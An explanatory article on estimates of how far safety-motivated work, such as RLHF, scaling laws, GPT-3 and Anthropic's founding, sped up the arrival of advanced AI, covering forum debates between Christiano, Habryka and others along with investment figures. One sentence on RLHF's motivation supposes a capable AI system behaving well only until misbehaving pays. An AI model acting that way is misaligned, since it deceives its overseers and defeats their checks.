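# Estimates of how far safety-motivated work brought advanced AI forward

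## What the estimates measure and which work they concern

Some researchers who worried early about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also helped build it. They developed methods for training language models (programs that learn to predict and write text), and several founded a company that now competes to make the most capable ones. They and their critics have since argued over how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive because of that work. Here, AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though some people making estimates define it differently or refer to "powerful" AI instead.

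The estimates range from a few days to more than a decade. Paul Christiano, who worked on one of the disputed methods at OpenAI, guesses "a few days" for his own part, in a footnote to Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In Habryka and Pace (2023), *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, two organisers explained why they were closing a workspace for AI-safety researchers in Berkeley. One commenter there put the effect of a whole community at around five years, and others discussed whether it could exceed ten. Much of the difference, a factor of several hundred, comes from what each estimate covers. Christiano was counting one person's work over about four years, while the commenter was counting everything that followed from a set of ideas, including companies, so someone could consistently believe both estimates.

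Most of the numbers are also informal. People offered them in forum threads, often with the word "guess" attached.

### Four disputed contributions

The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The current debate mostly starts from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, both mentioned again below, were among the co-authors.

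In ordinary reinforcement learning a program tries things out and collects a numerical reward, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. Nobody knows how to write that formula for scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare instead. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

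e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

which works much like the rating system in chess: the wider the gap in scores, the surer the prediction. The program then practises to raise its predicted score, while people go on comparing fresh clips and the reward model goes on learning from them. Since the reward model stands in for the person nearly all the time, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of human time sufficed to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

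With a language model, people compare two written answers to the same request instead of clips. The main alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. People dispute how much RLHF adds beyond that.

The motive for the work was alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Christiano had written about the approach since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people evaluate a model's actions, but he expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until misbehaving was to its advantage. He wanted the basic version working so that researchers could study its failures and build fixes. He planned to have it running on language models by mid-2018, and a team under Geoffrey Irving, a colleague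 at OpenAI, finished the first such project in 2019. Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the same basic approach to RLHF and describe their own contribution as scaling it up to harder problems, so the idea would have existed without their paper.

Scaling laws came next, in January 2020. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power ("compute") that goes into its training. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. For size alone, with enough data, the curve was

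L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which is a fall of about 5%. That sounds feeble, and in a sense it is: if the law went on holding, halving the loss through size alone would take a model roughly nine thousand times larger. Compute had a similar curve, on which ten times as much buys a loss about 11% lower.

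The regularity is commercially useful because a laboratory that trusts the curve can predict the loss a very expensive training run will reach before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, making the model about five times larger for a tenfold increase in compute. They warned that the loss must eventually flatten out, but had seen no sign of this yet. A lower loss does not necessarily mean a more useful model, and it does not measure progress towards AGI, so the formula cannot be used to predict when any advance will happen.

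Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the scaling-laws research, Brown worked on the model code, and Amodei provided guidance. The third contribution, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, followed within months. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling-laws experiments, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the early scaling work "somewhat led to GPT-3", because the predictable gains gave its builders the confidence to train a model that was costly by the standards of the time. He did not claim that GPT-3 would have been impossible without that work.

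In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders (Coconote carries an unofficial transcript), Amodei recalled that the whole reason for scaling up models was that those of the day "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. Chris Olah, another founder, added that the scaling work sat within OpenAI's safety team, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help others take the team and its concerns seriously. These recollections deserve some caution because the founders by then ran a company that depends on scaling, but they show how hard it is to define "safety work". If GPT-3 grew partly out of a wish to test RLHF, an estimate for RLHF could reasonably include some of GPT-3 or leave it out. One commenter under Christiano's post thought that the better case against safety-motivated researchers was their involvement in training language models at all, and that RLHF was a side issue.

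Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the last of the four. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe, more strongly than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving almost without limit as they were given more compute, and that compute alone would not teach a model what its values should be. The group left to act on both beliefs. Daniela Amodei described the company, in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, as a research bet on "steerable, interpretable and reliable" systems. Critics worry about the belief in compute because it commits a safety-minded company to building ever more capable models. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were all among the founders, so the same few people were involved in most of this history, and estimates for the separate pieces overlap.

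### Speed-ups and the worlds they compare

A speed-up, in the sense that matters here, is a difference between two dates:

speed-up = counterfactual arrival date − actual arrival date.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the contribution in question. If AGI arrives in 2035 and would otherwise have arrived in 2036, the speed-up is one year. The counterfactual date can never be observed, and the actual date is still in the future on most definitions of AGI.

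People also use "acceleration" to mean a faster rate of progress, which is different from a shift in dates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, for example, includes a guess that AI progress would double in pace if researchers' labour went about five times faster. Converting a faster rate into a shift in dates requires knowing how long it lasts. Six months at double pace produce a year's worth of progress, so later milestones arrive six months earlier.

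The estimates are hard to interpret mostly because "without safety-motivated work" is ambiguous. It could mean removing any of at least five sorts of thing, and each removal gives a different scenario to compare with what actually happened.

An estimate of one person's effect assumes that everyone else would have kept working without them. Christiano's estimate of a few days is of this kind. It covers his involvement in RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, so it is little evidence of the effect of RLHF as a whole. If a technique is removed instead, the same talented people remain and have time to try other techniques. Removing a product release removes even less, because the underlying model would have existed even if OpenAI had not released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In the thread under Christiano's post, one participant guessed that the release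 had an effect of 1 to 4 weeks, and another guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

It is hard to estimate what would have happened without a company, because its staff could have worked elsewhere. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and advanced the technology there, or gone somewhere that advanced it more slowly. The estimate also depends on when the company is imagined to disappear. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little" for the company's present activity, where timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level. It treats Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI as separate matters.

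The largest counterfactual removes a whole community. Oliver Habryka argued in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that ideas about AI alignment, together with the effective altruism and rationality communities in which they spread, played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, removing the community might also remove all three companies, where people developed RLHF, the scaling laws and GPT-3. But some of those people would presumably have gone into AI for other reasons.

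Each estimator has to estimate replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, and how soon. Two people who agree on everything that happened can still reach very different estimates of it.

A reader also cannot add the separate estimates together to get a total. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to everything the company achieved, so adding their impacts counts the company's achievements twice. Something similar could hold for a training method and a large model that were each useful mainly because of the other.

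### Early starts, early finishes and averages

Suppose that safety-motivated researchers introduce a technique in 2020 that would otherwise have appeared in 2023. The technique arrives three years earlier, but whether AGI also arrives earlier depends on what else AGI requires. The table gives five equally likely scenarios, all with invented numbers.

| What AGI has to wait for | Arrival without the early start | Arrival with it | Speed-up |
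|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, which come soon | 2030 | 2030 | 0 years |
| Cheaper chips, a little later | 2032 | 2032 | 0 years |
| Cheaper chips, later still | 2035 | 2035 | 0 years |
| Long work on the technique itself | 2040 | 2037 | 3 years |
| Investors, who lose interest unless success comes early | 2060 | 2045 | 15 years |

The three-year head start doesn't bring advanced AI forward if chips are the bottleneck, because the necessary hardware arrives on the same date either way. If the technique is the bottleneck, advanced AI arrives the full three years earlier. In the last row, the early result saves more than three years because it also keeps money in a field that would otherwise have lost it.

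The median arrival date, with as many outcomes before it as after it, is 2035 in both columns. The expected speed-up is the average over all five cases, (0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 15) / 5, or 3.6 years, and most of it comes from the 15-year case. A person with these beliefs could truthfully report that the work started three years early, that it left the median date unchanged, or that it brought AGI forward by 3.6 years in expectation. The commenter who suggested five years for the safety community also said "in expectation", so the figure alone doesn't show how much of it reflects the likely course of events and how much comes from a few unlikely worlds in which AGI would have taken far longer.

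### The present range of AGI forecasts

How large such a shift looks depends on how far away AGI is, and forecasts from 2026 differ on that by decades. As of July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median year of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since the institute's question is about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median years also assume that AGI comes before 2100.

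A speed-up of a few days, or even sixteen weeks, is too small to detect given that spread, so observing when AGI arrives will never confirm or refute an estimate of that size. Five years is large by comparison, particularly for anyone with short timelines. If the Metaculus date for a general system is right, a five-year speed-up means that without the safety community the system would have arrived in October 2037, eleven years from now instead of six.

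## Estimates from a researcher's share of total effort

One way to estimate the effect of a person's work is to guess what share of a period's progress they were responsible for, then convert that share into time. Christiano did this in the footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he guessed a few days. He added the footnote long after publishing the post in January 2023, because readers had interpreted the post so differently. He would "wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years.

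### From tenths of a percent to days

Christiano shows no working, but his figures fit a simple sum. Four years are 1,461 days, and

speed-up = share of progress × length of the period.

A share of 0.1% gives 0.001 × 1,461 days, or about 1.5 days, and 0.3% gives about 4.4 days. At 0.3%, the field would have taken until the first week of January 2021 to get as far without him as it actually got by the end of 2020. A share of 0.5% would give about a week, the figure he uses when he later discusses the downside.

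The rank and the percentage are at least compatible. Everyone ranked above him contributed at least as much as he did, so if he was 100th with 0.3%, the top 100 produced at least 30% of all progress. If he was 11th, the top 11 produced at least 3.3%. Neither is absurd. If he had claimed 3%, he could hardly have been 100th, because the top 100 would then have produced at least 300% of all progress.

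Christiano writes that the figure is in some sense a big acceleration for one person. He thinks it did little harm because people were doing so little work on reducing AI risk in any one week of 2018 that losing a week made little difference.

The calculation assumes that progress can be divided in proportion to effort. In the body of the post, Christiano gives reasons to expect a safety researcher's share to be small, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people, they aren't trying to accelerate anything effectively, and the returns to many people working at once diminish. If, for illustration, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the number of people, removing 1% of them slows the field to √0.99, or about 0.995, of its former pace. That is a loss of about 0.5%, compared with 1% from a straight headcount.

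These estimates hold only if the remaining researchers can do roughly what the missing one did. A researcher with an idea that nobody else would have had for three years contributes far more than their share of the headcount. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation, but thinks that most safety researchers who worry about acceleration haven't engaged with those details realistically.

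### Whether a small gain grows or shrinks

The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's argument on the grounds that progress compounds. If capabilities grow exponentially, a slight early push makes a large difference later, and AI could become dangerous much sooner.

A commenter there, apparently the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, replied that compounding changes nothing on that model, because the speed-up is the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain. If capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 0.3% today, the field moves log₂(1.003) = 0.0043 years ahead, or 1.6 days. Ten years later, capability and the absolute gap between the worlds with and without the push are both about a thousand times greater, but the world without the push is still only 1.6 days behind. Shah's point holds for any growth law in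 which the pace depends only on the level already reached. It can fail when the pace also depends on the supply of chips or on investors' moods, so the critics could still be right for a reason not shown in their graph.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) discusses language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Christiano guesses that bringing AI forward by a day now by improving such agents slows later progress by half a day, because it uses up easy improvements that a richer field would have made quickly. He is sympathetic to estimates of this later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days. He didn't apply this to his own years at OpenAI, but at half a day lost per day gained, 4.4 days would become 2.2.

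The critics also warn that if every alignment researcher reasoned like this, their small accelerations would add up. A hundred people with shares of 0.3% each would indeed account for 30% of four years, or 438 days. Christiano distrusts such totals. When he hears the most extreme worries about acceleration, he often feels that the supposed causes explain "way more than 100%" of the variance in the pace of progress.

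That complaint is less decisive than it sounds because, as a commenter under his RLHF post pointed out, effects don't have to add up to 100% the way variances do. Suppose 100 independent events each move the date of AGI by ten days, some earlier and some later. The effects total 1,000 days if one ignores their direction, but the typical combined shift is only 10 × √100, or 100 days, because most of them cancel. So a long list of ten-day effects isn't suspicious. But the accelerations that people attribute to safety work all move the date earlier, so they don't cancel.

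### A small part of a large field

Christiano had made the general argument two years before the RLHF post, in *AMA*, a forum question session held on 30 April and 1 May 2021. Someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out badly for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. He gave five possibilities in rough order of plausibility, starting with crowding out people who would have done better alignment work and ending with hastening the arrival of dangerous AI.

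Even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he argued, he would be "a small part of that effort", and he wasn't trying to advance it. He was a much larger fraction of the work that the world would miss out on if the field moved too fast. Comparing these two shares is sensible, but it requires a view on how much harm a lost day does.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, in which he reasons about benefits in the same way, supplies some of the missing numbers. If really solving alignment cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and few people work on it, one more person could easily do a thousandth of the job, which gives one chance in 20,000 of averting disaster. If losing a whole year of preparation raised the risk by one percentage point (an invented figure), losing 4.4 days would add about one chance in 8,300 of disaster, more than the extra person's benefit. Christiano's own share of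 alignment work was presumably well above a thousandth, though, and at a hundredth the benefit would be one chance in 2,000, which outweighs the harm. He conceded that his comfort depended on alignment work actually helping. If it helped little, he said, he'd have more important reasons to stop doing it.

One reply in the session, apparently by Beth Barnes, addressed the weak point in this kind of estimate. The podcast episode *The most important graph in AI right now* introduces Barnes as the chief executive of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She argued that anyone who thinks the safety community is broadly correct must also think it is right about some important things in AI development that most machine-learning researchers get wrong. People with that advantage might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. She still thought Christiano's overall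 point stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else.

Scaling laws and GPT-3 fit her description fairly well, since safety-minded people had bet on larger models early. But safety researchers who were right about the direction could still be wrong about the details. One commenter under the RLHF post recalled expecting certain follow-up methods to start working at a modest model size and being off by about two orders of magnitude.

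### Whom to count

If safety-minded people had a better idea of where AI was going, it is odd to compare them with everyone who published on machine learning. Comparing them only with people who were then trying to build AGI would greatly change the estimate.

Nobody in these debates gives a headcount for 2017 to 2020, so the table uses 20,000 machine-learning researchers, 200 of them aiming at AGI, which are invented round numbers. Progress is assumed to be proportional to effort, and the one person and the thirty people are all counted among the 200.

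| Who counts as the field | Effective size | One person over four years | Thirty people over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine-learning researcher, equally | 20,000 | 1.8 hours | 2.2 days |
| Everyone, but those not aiming at AGI count a tenth | 2,180 | 16 hours | 20 days |
| Everyone, but those not aiming at AGI count a hundredth | 398 | 3.7 days | 110 days |
| Only those aiming at AGI | 200 | 7.3 days | 219 days |

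The top and bottom rows differ only in who is counted, but the result for the group of thirty changes a hundredfold, from about two days to seven months.

Counting only people who aimed at AGI overstates their share, because it assumes that everyone else's work contributed nothing to AGI. Language models depend on chips, software and network designs from people who had no interest in AGI, or who thought it a silly goal. It is more reasonable to give their work less weight than to ignore it. A commenter on the RLHF post, apparently Oliver Habryka, said he had "historically randomly guessed" that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to bring AGI closer as a dollar spent on AGI research itself. He was hugely uncertain about this ratio, and he was talking about money. Applying it to people gives the 20 days in the table, since 19,800 people at a tenth of the weight still count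 for almost ten times as much as 200 people at full weight.

Christiano's own 0.3% is what an average member of a field of 333 people would contribute. If the field had 20,000 people, he was claiming about sixty times the average. So the figure in his footnote already allows for much of what Barnes said, at least in his own case, and is not a simple headcount. But his remark that safety researchers are "a small fraction of people", taken by itself, suggests the wide denominator, and someone who applied it to the whole group of thirty could easily get an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten or more.

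### Now that AGI is a common ambition

Nikola Jurkovic, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has urged readers to encourage smart friends outside AI safety to move into the field. Such recruits could end up accelerating AI, and forum participants have argued about how likely that is with the 2021 session in mind.

One critic thought the small-share argument might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The critic believed that these two companies account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress and that safety researchers are closely tied to both. A defender answered that the safety community did a somewhat small share of all capabilities work (work that makes AI more powerful or useful) but a considerably larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, which was why it ended up helping to create the companies. The defender thought Barnes's reply had held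 up well but described a situation that has passed, because AGI is now "in the water supply" and one more recruit stands out much less.

With the same invented numbers, one person in a group of 200 speeds up progress by 1.8 days for each year of work. If the group grows to 5,000, the same person's yearly effect falls to under two hours. The defender offered this expectation tentatively, and it is about newcomers, so it does not apply to what people had already done by 2021.

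The critic disputed the numerator, wanting to count helping to found an AGI laboratory as capabilities work in its own right. A co-founder who raises money and hires people may do no research, so an estimate based on share of research would put that person's speed-up at zero, which can't be right. Crediting the co-founder with everything the company ever does is no better. A share of effort is a poor measure of someone whose main effect is on what other people do.

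Another disagreement was over whether being right early still gives an advantage. The critic argued that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become socially acceptable, and that such people won't be the ones to work out what comes next. In the critic's view, many people even at DeepMind and OpenAI still don't take superintelligence or recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving AI) seriously, while staff at Anthropic do, which helped the company catch up from far behind. A METR employee, however, said in another thread that the companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and explicitly aim for it. Both could be true if leaders have adopted a goal that many of their researchers privately doubt. In that case, taking the idea seriously would still give an advantage, but a smaller one than in 2018.

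### Whether METR's measurements speed AI up

The same critic suggested that Barnes was now making a mistake similar to Christiano's by underestimating how much METR speeds up AI development. METR describes its mission as publishing evidence about AI capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Its best-known result is a chart of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have been doubling every several months. An estimate based on headcount would attribute almost no speed-up to METR, because its staff don't build frontier models. Any speed-up has to come through the investors and companies that read its results.

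*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post by someone who had made one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's chart has probably raised funding for AI. Its main evidence is that partners at the venture-capital firm Sequoia cited the chart in January 2026 as the exponential curve to bet on. Other investors tend to follow Sequoia. The post also compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, which became partly self-fulfilling because manufacturers invested to keep up with it. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar suspicion about investment, but disclaims any knowledge of what happens in boardrooms. It also criticizes the chart for relying on only 14 tasks in the range where frontier models advanced during 2025.

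The Sequoia article shows that investors read the chart, but not that they would have invested less without it, since much else was also persuading them. A commenter under *Measuring is not enough anymore* noted that METR released the chart on 19 March 2025, too late to have affected any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could still have had an effect after that.

The METR employee, speaking personally, conceded that it is hard to draw attention to something like time horizon during a boom without feeding the boom, but said that the public, unlike the companies, needed persuading. If the chart's main effect were to draw investment towards recursive self-improvement, the employee would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, and to publish or leak plans to reach a 16-hour horizon by a given quarter. Moore's law probably sped up chipmaking because companies planned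 for the next step, which the employee thought was much harder to do with time horizons. METR had also taken some care to avoid starting a race. It published no leaderboard, didn't colour the models by company and kept many of its tasks private. An employee of an AI company added in the same thread that ordinary customers don't know or care about benchmark results, and that the company's own interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR.

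Both answers are reasonable, but they come from people with a stake in the matter, and outsiders might never see the signs that the METR employee would look for. Nobody on either side estimates METR's effect in days or weeks.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate is a ratio in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which Christiano wrote at the request of METR's staff when the group was called ARC Evals. His "wild guess" is that sharing such information does 5 to 10 times as much good as the acceleration does harm. He also thinks that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. If that means 20%, his ratio implies that the acceleration adds 2% to 4% to the risk, which is much more than "a few days" would suggest. His estimate covers everyone who shares such information, not just METR. Christiano says he had encouraged the project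 from the start.

Some funders have also supported measurement work while accepting that it accelerates AI. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy planned to fund better measurements of what language models can do, and expected the work to shorten timelines. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* describes how she first asked 47 relatively senior people in AI safety whether the plan would do more good than harm. Thirty answered: 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. The respondents included Christiano, who is married to Cotra, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Cotra had tried to include the main schools of thought, but people who doubted the plan may have been less inclined to reply. She asked whether the benefits outweighed the acceleration, but not how large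 the acceleration would be.

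## Estimates from the effect on investment

OpenAI built ChatGPT with a small part of the field's effort, but its release in November 2022 changed how other companies spent their money. One way to estimate such an effect is to guess how much extra investment the release caused, then convert that into how much sooner advanced AI would arrive. Habryka and Christiano did this in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (Who wrote which comment is inferred from the post's footnote, which mentions "Oliver's comments", and from another commenter's mention of "paul's comment above".) Christiano's final estimate was 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks.

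### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka began by guessing that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already caused. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano replied that this ignored what would have happened anyway. He thought ChatGPT drew attention because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed soon regardless, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also doubted that the reception had added $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to investment in OpenAI. Habryka answered that he had not meant investment in OpenAI alone. He thought most of the increase was probably a mixture of money Google was reallocating internally and extra investment across the AI industry.

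Christiano then asked how much total AI investment Habryka expected in 2023, and how much that total could vary. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new startups and organisations and the rest staying inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He put the variation between years at around 50%, and thought about half of it depended on how well AI products did. That product-dependent half came to $50–125 billion, of which $10 billion is between 8% and 20%. He thought that share was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years.

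This cleared up much of the disagreement, because Christiano had been assuming a narrower definition of AI investment. Adding $10 billion to $200–500 billion is a rise of 2–5%, and he was "probably happy to agree" to that. He guessed that such a rise could bring AGI forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He also guessed that AGI would come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. This second estimate is presumably higher because he thought the release had also accelerated AI in other ways. He said he hadn't thought about it much.

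Habryka accepted the percentage but disagreed with Christiano's estimate in weeks. He expected much of the extra money to go directly toward AGI, so he guessed that each extra dollar would bring AGI closer by 3 to 5 times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to racing between companies, and he expected the first extra dollars to attract more investment. He therefore estimated 8 to 16 weeks in expectation, which he called not "enormously far away" from Christiano's estimate.

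He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after analysts reported that it was the fastest-growing consumer application on record. The increase would imply $15 billion, or 12 to 24 weeks, though he did not restate either figure. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, but others in the thread disputed this.

### A formula for converting money into time

Neither of them showed how to get from a percentage to a number of weeks. For illustration, suppose that AI investment grows by a factor G every year and that AGI arrives when yearly investment reaches some fixed level. A lasting rise of x then brings AGI forward by

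time saved = ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is simply how long investment would have taken to grow by x on its own.

| Growth in investment | Time saved by a 2% rise | Time saved by a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 18 days | 44 days |
| 2 times a year | 10 days | 26 days |

The faster investment is growing, the less a given rise matters, because the field would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

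The estimates in the table range from a week and a half to just over six weeks, which is more than Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks. He said his answer depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth would have happened anyway, how quickly returns diminish and how important skilled people are. Most of these considerations lower the estimate. For example, if researchers' better methods would triple what a dollar achieves each year regardless of investment, and investment doubles each year, the overall gain is sixfold. A 5% rise in money would then save ln(1.05) / ln(6) years, or 10 days instead of 26. If skilled people are scarce, 5% more money also buys less than 5% more research.

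The rise in investment also has to last to have a large effect. If investment returns to its old path after a year, only the extra $10 billion remains, and its value shrinks as the field grows. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending (money for data centres, chips and other equipment) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 at a total of $720–740 billion. That is about $2 billion a day, or $10 billion in five days, so Christiano's "less than a week" for a one-year rise looks reasonable.

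### Money aimed at AGI

Habryka's multiplier of three to five makes a 2–5% rise in investment equivalent to a 6–25% rise. If investment doubles every year, the formula converts that to 4 to 17 weeks. The multiplier could therefore account for most of his 8 to 16 weeks without any contribution from racing.

Together with his tenfold ratio between AGI research and AI applications, the multiplier implies that AGI research received a much larger share of the extra money than of AI investment overall. If 10% of all AI investment in 2023 was for AGI research, the average dollar had 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 times the effect of a dollar of AGI research. For the extra money to have three times the average effect per dollar, about 52% of it had to go to AGI research, and for five times, about 94%. If AGI research already received 25% of the total, the multiplier could be at most about 3.

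The high end therefore requires that AGI research started with a small share of AI money and received nearly all of the new money. The first condition is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories, though it expects their share to grow. The second condition is less plausible, because much of Google's response to ChatGPT presumably went into products.

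Anyone who uses the multiplier of 3 to 5 has to keep the broad definition of AI investment. The multiplier gives a rise of 6–25%, which is what $10 billion would be if total investment were only $40–170 billion. It therefore has the same effect as excluding most of the less relevant spending, and doing both would count the same consideration twice.

The possibility of a race is harder to check. To use invented figures, a 5% chance that ChatGPT set off a race that brought AGI forward by two years (104 weeks) would by itself add about 5 weeks to the expected speed-up.

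Habryka worried more about the number of companies involved than about the weeks. He thought AI would be much harder to regulate if both Microsoft and Google were pursuing it at full strength, and he regarded both as less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. Another commenter thought their involvement could make regulation easier, because large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't. Sudden breakthroughs might also increase public support for regulation. If so, the release could have slowed AI down later, but nobody in the thread estimated the size of this effect.

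### Credits that sum to more than the total

Before they agreed on the percentage, Christiano had objected to Habryka's method of assigning credit. Many things had affected AI investment: OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the unexpected success of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and the original release of GPT-3. Christiano wrote that the causes had to add up to 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%", and he thought the total would be far more than 100% if each received credit on the scale that Habryka was giving ChatGPT.

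He then corrected himself in Habryka's defence, noting that effects, unlike variances, don't have to add up to 100%. If investment typically deviates from its expected level by $100 billion, there could be 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion.

The correction helps Habryka more than either of them said, because it would have let him defend an effect of $10 billion while attributing a much smaller share of the variance to ChatGPT. Variance is the square of the typical deviation. If total investment is $200 billion and the typical deviation is 50%, or $100 billion, the variance is 100², or 10,000, and the products' half is 5,000. An effect of $10 billion accounts for 10², or 100, which is 2% of the products' half rather than the 20% Habryka calculated. If total investment is $500 billion, the share is 0.3% rather than his 8%.

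By the same arithmetic, Habryka's shares look large. If ChatGPT accounted for 8–20% of the variance due to products, its effect on investment was $32–50 billion, several times what he claimed. Habryka replied that he had been doing the maths "a bit wrong" and would think about how to adjust his estimates, though he suspected he had been allowing for this intuitively.

The commenter who gave the example of two co-founders who each needed the other applied it to this case. Google might not have invested more without OpenAI's original demonstration of RLHF, and it might not have done so under different leaders either. If so, the demonstration and the leaders each have a counterfactual effect equal to all of the extra investment, and the two effects sum to twice the extra investment. This is not a mistake as long as nobody treats the sum as an amount of money.

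So a total above 100% doesn't refute Habryka. Christiano's point about replaceability is a stronger objection, because it concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors, ChatGPT started the investment boom at most 15 weeks early. AGI would come 15 weeks sooner only if everything else it needs also moved forward by that much. Fifteen weeks is close to the top of Habryka's range, so on Christiano's account of the history, even an 8-week speedup requires more than half of the head start to remain by the time AGI arrives. Habryka could answer that GPT-4 might have drawn less attention from investors without ChatGPT, or that an early surprise made companies compete harder for years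 afterwards.

### AI investment since 2023

Habryka's guess of about $100 billion for startups was close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI statistics, puts private investment in AI companies at $104 billion in 2023. The survey's broader total also includes mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Private investment only ($ billion) |
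|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 145 |
| 2022 | 253 | 113 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 |
| 2024 | 253 | 151 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 |

The 2023 total is at the low end of Habryka's $200–500 billion range, but the series excludes publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research and infrastructure, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026). At least half of Habryka's total was internal spending by large companies, and he expected some of the $10 billion to be internal spending too.

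Capital spending is the nearest available measure of that missing part. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings to track the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It grew by 70% a year after GPT-4 came out and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. Working back at that rate gives about $170 billion for 2023. Not all of this was for AI, and Fitzgerald notes that only 44% of Amazon's capital spending over ten years went to its cloud business. But capital spending also leaves out researchers' salaries. These figures make the lower half of Habryka's $100–400 billion range for internal investment more believable. If the total was $200–300 billion, $10 billion would be a rise of roughly 3–5%.

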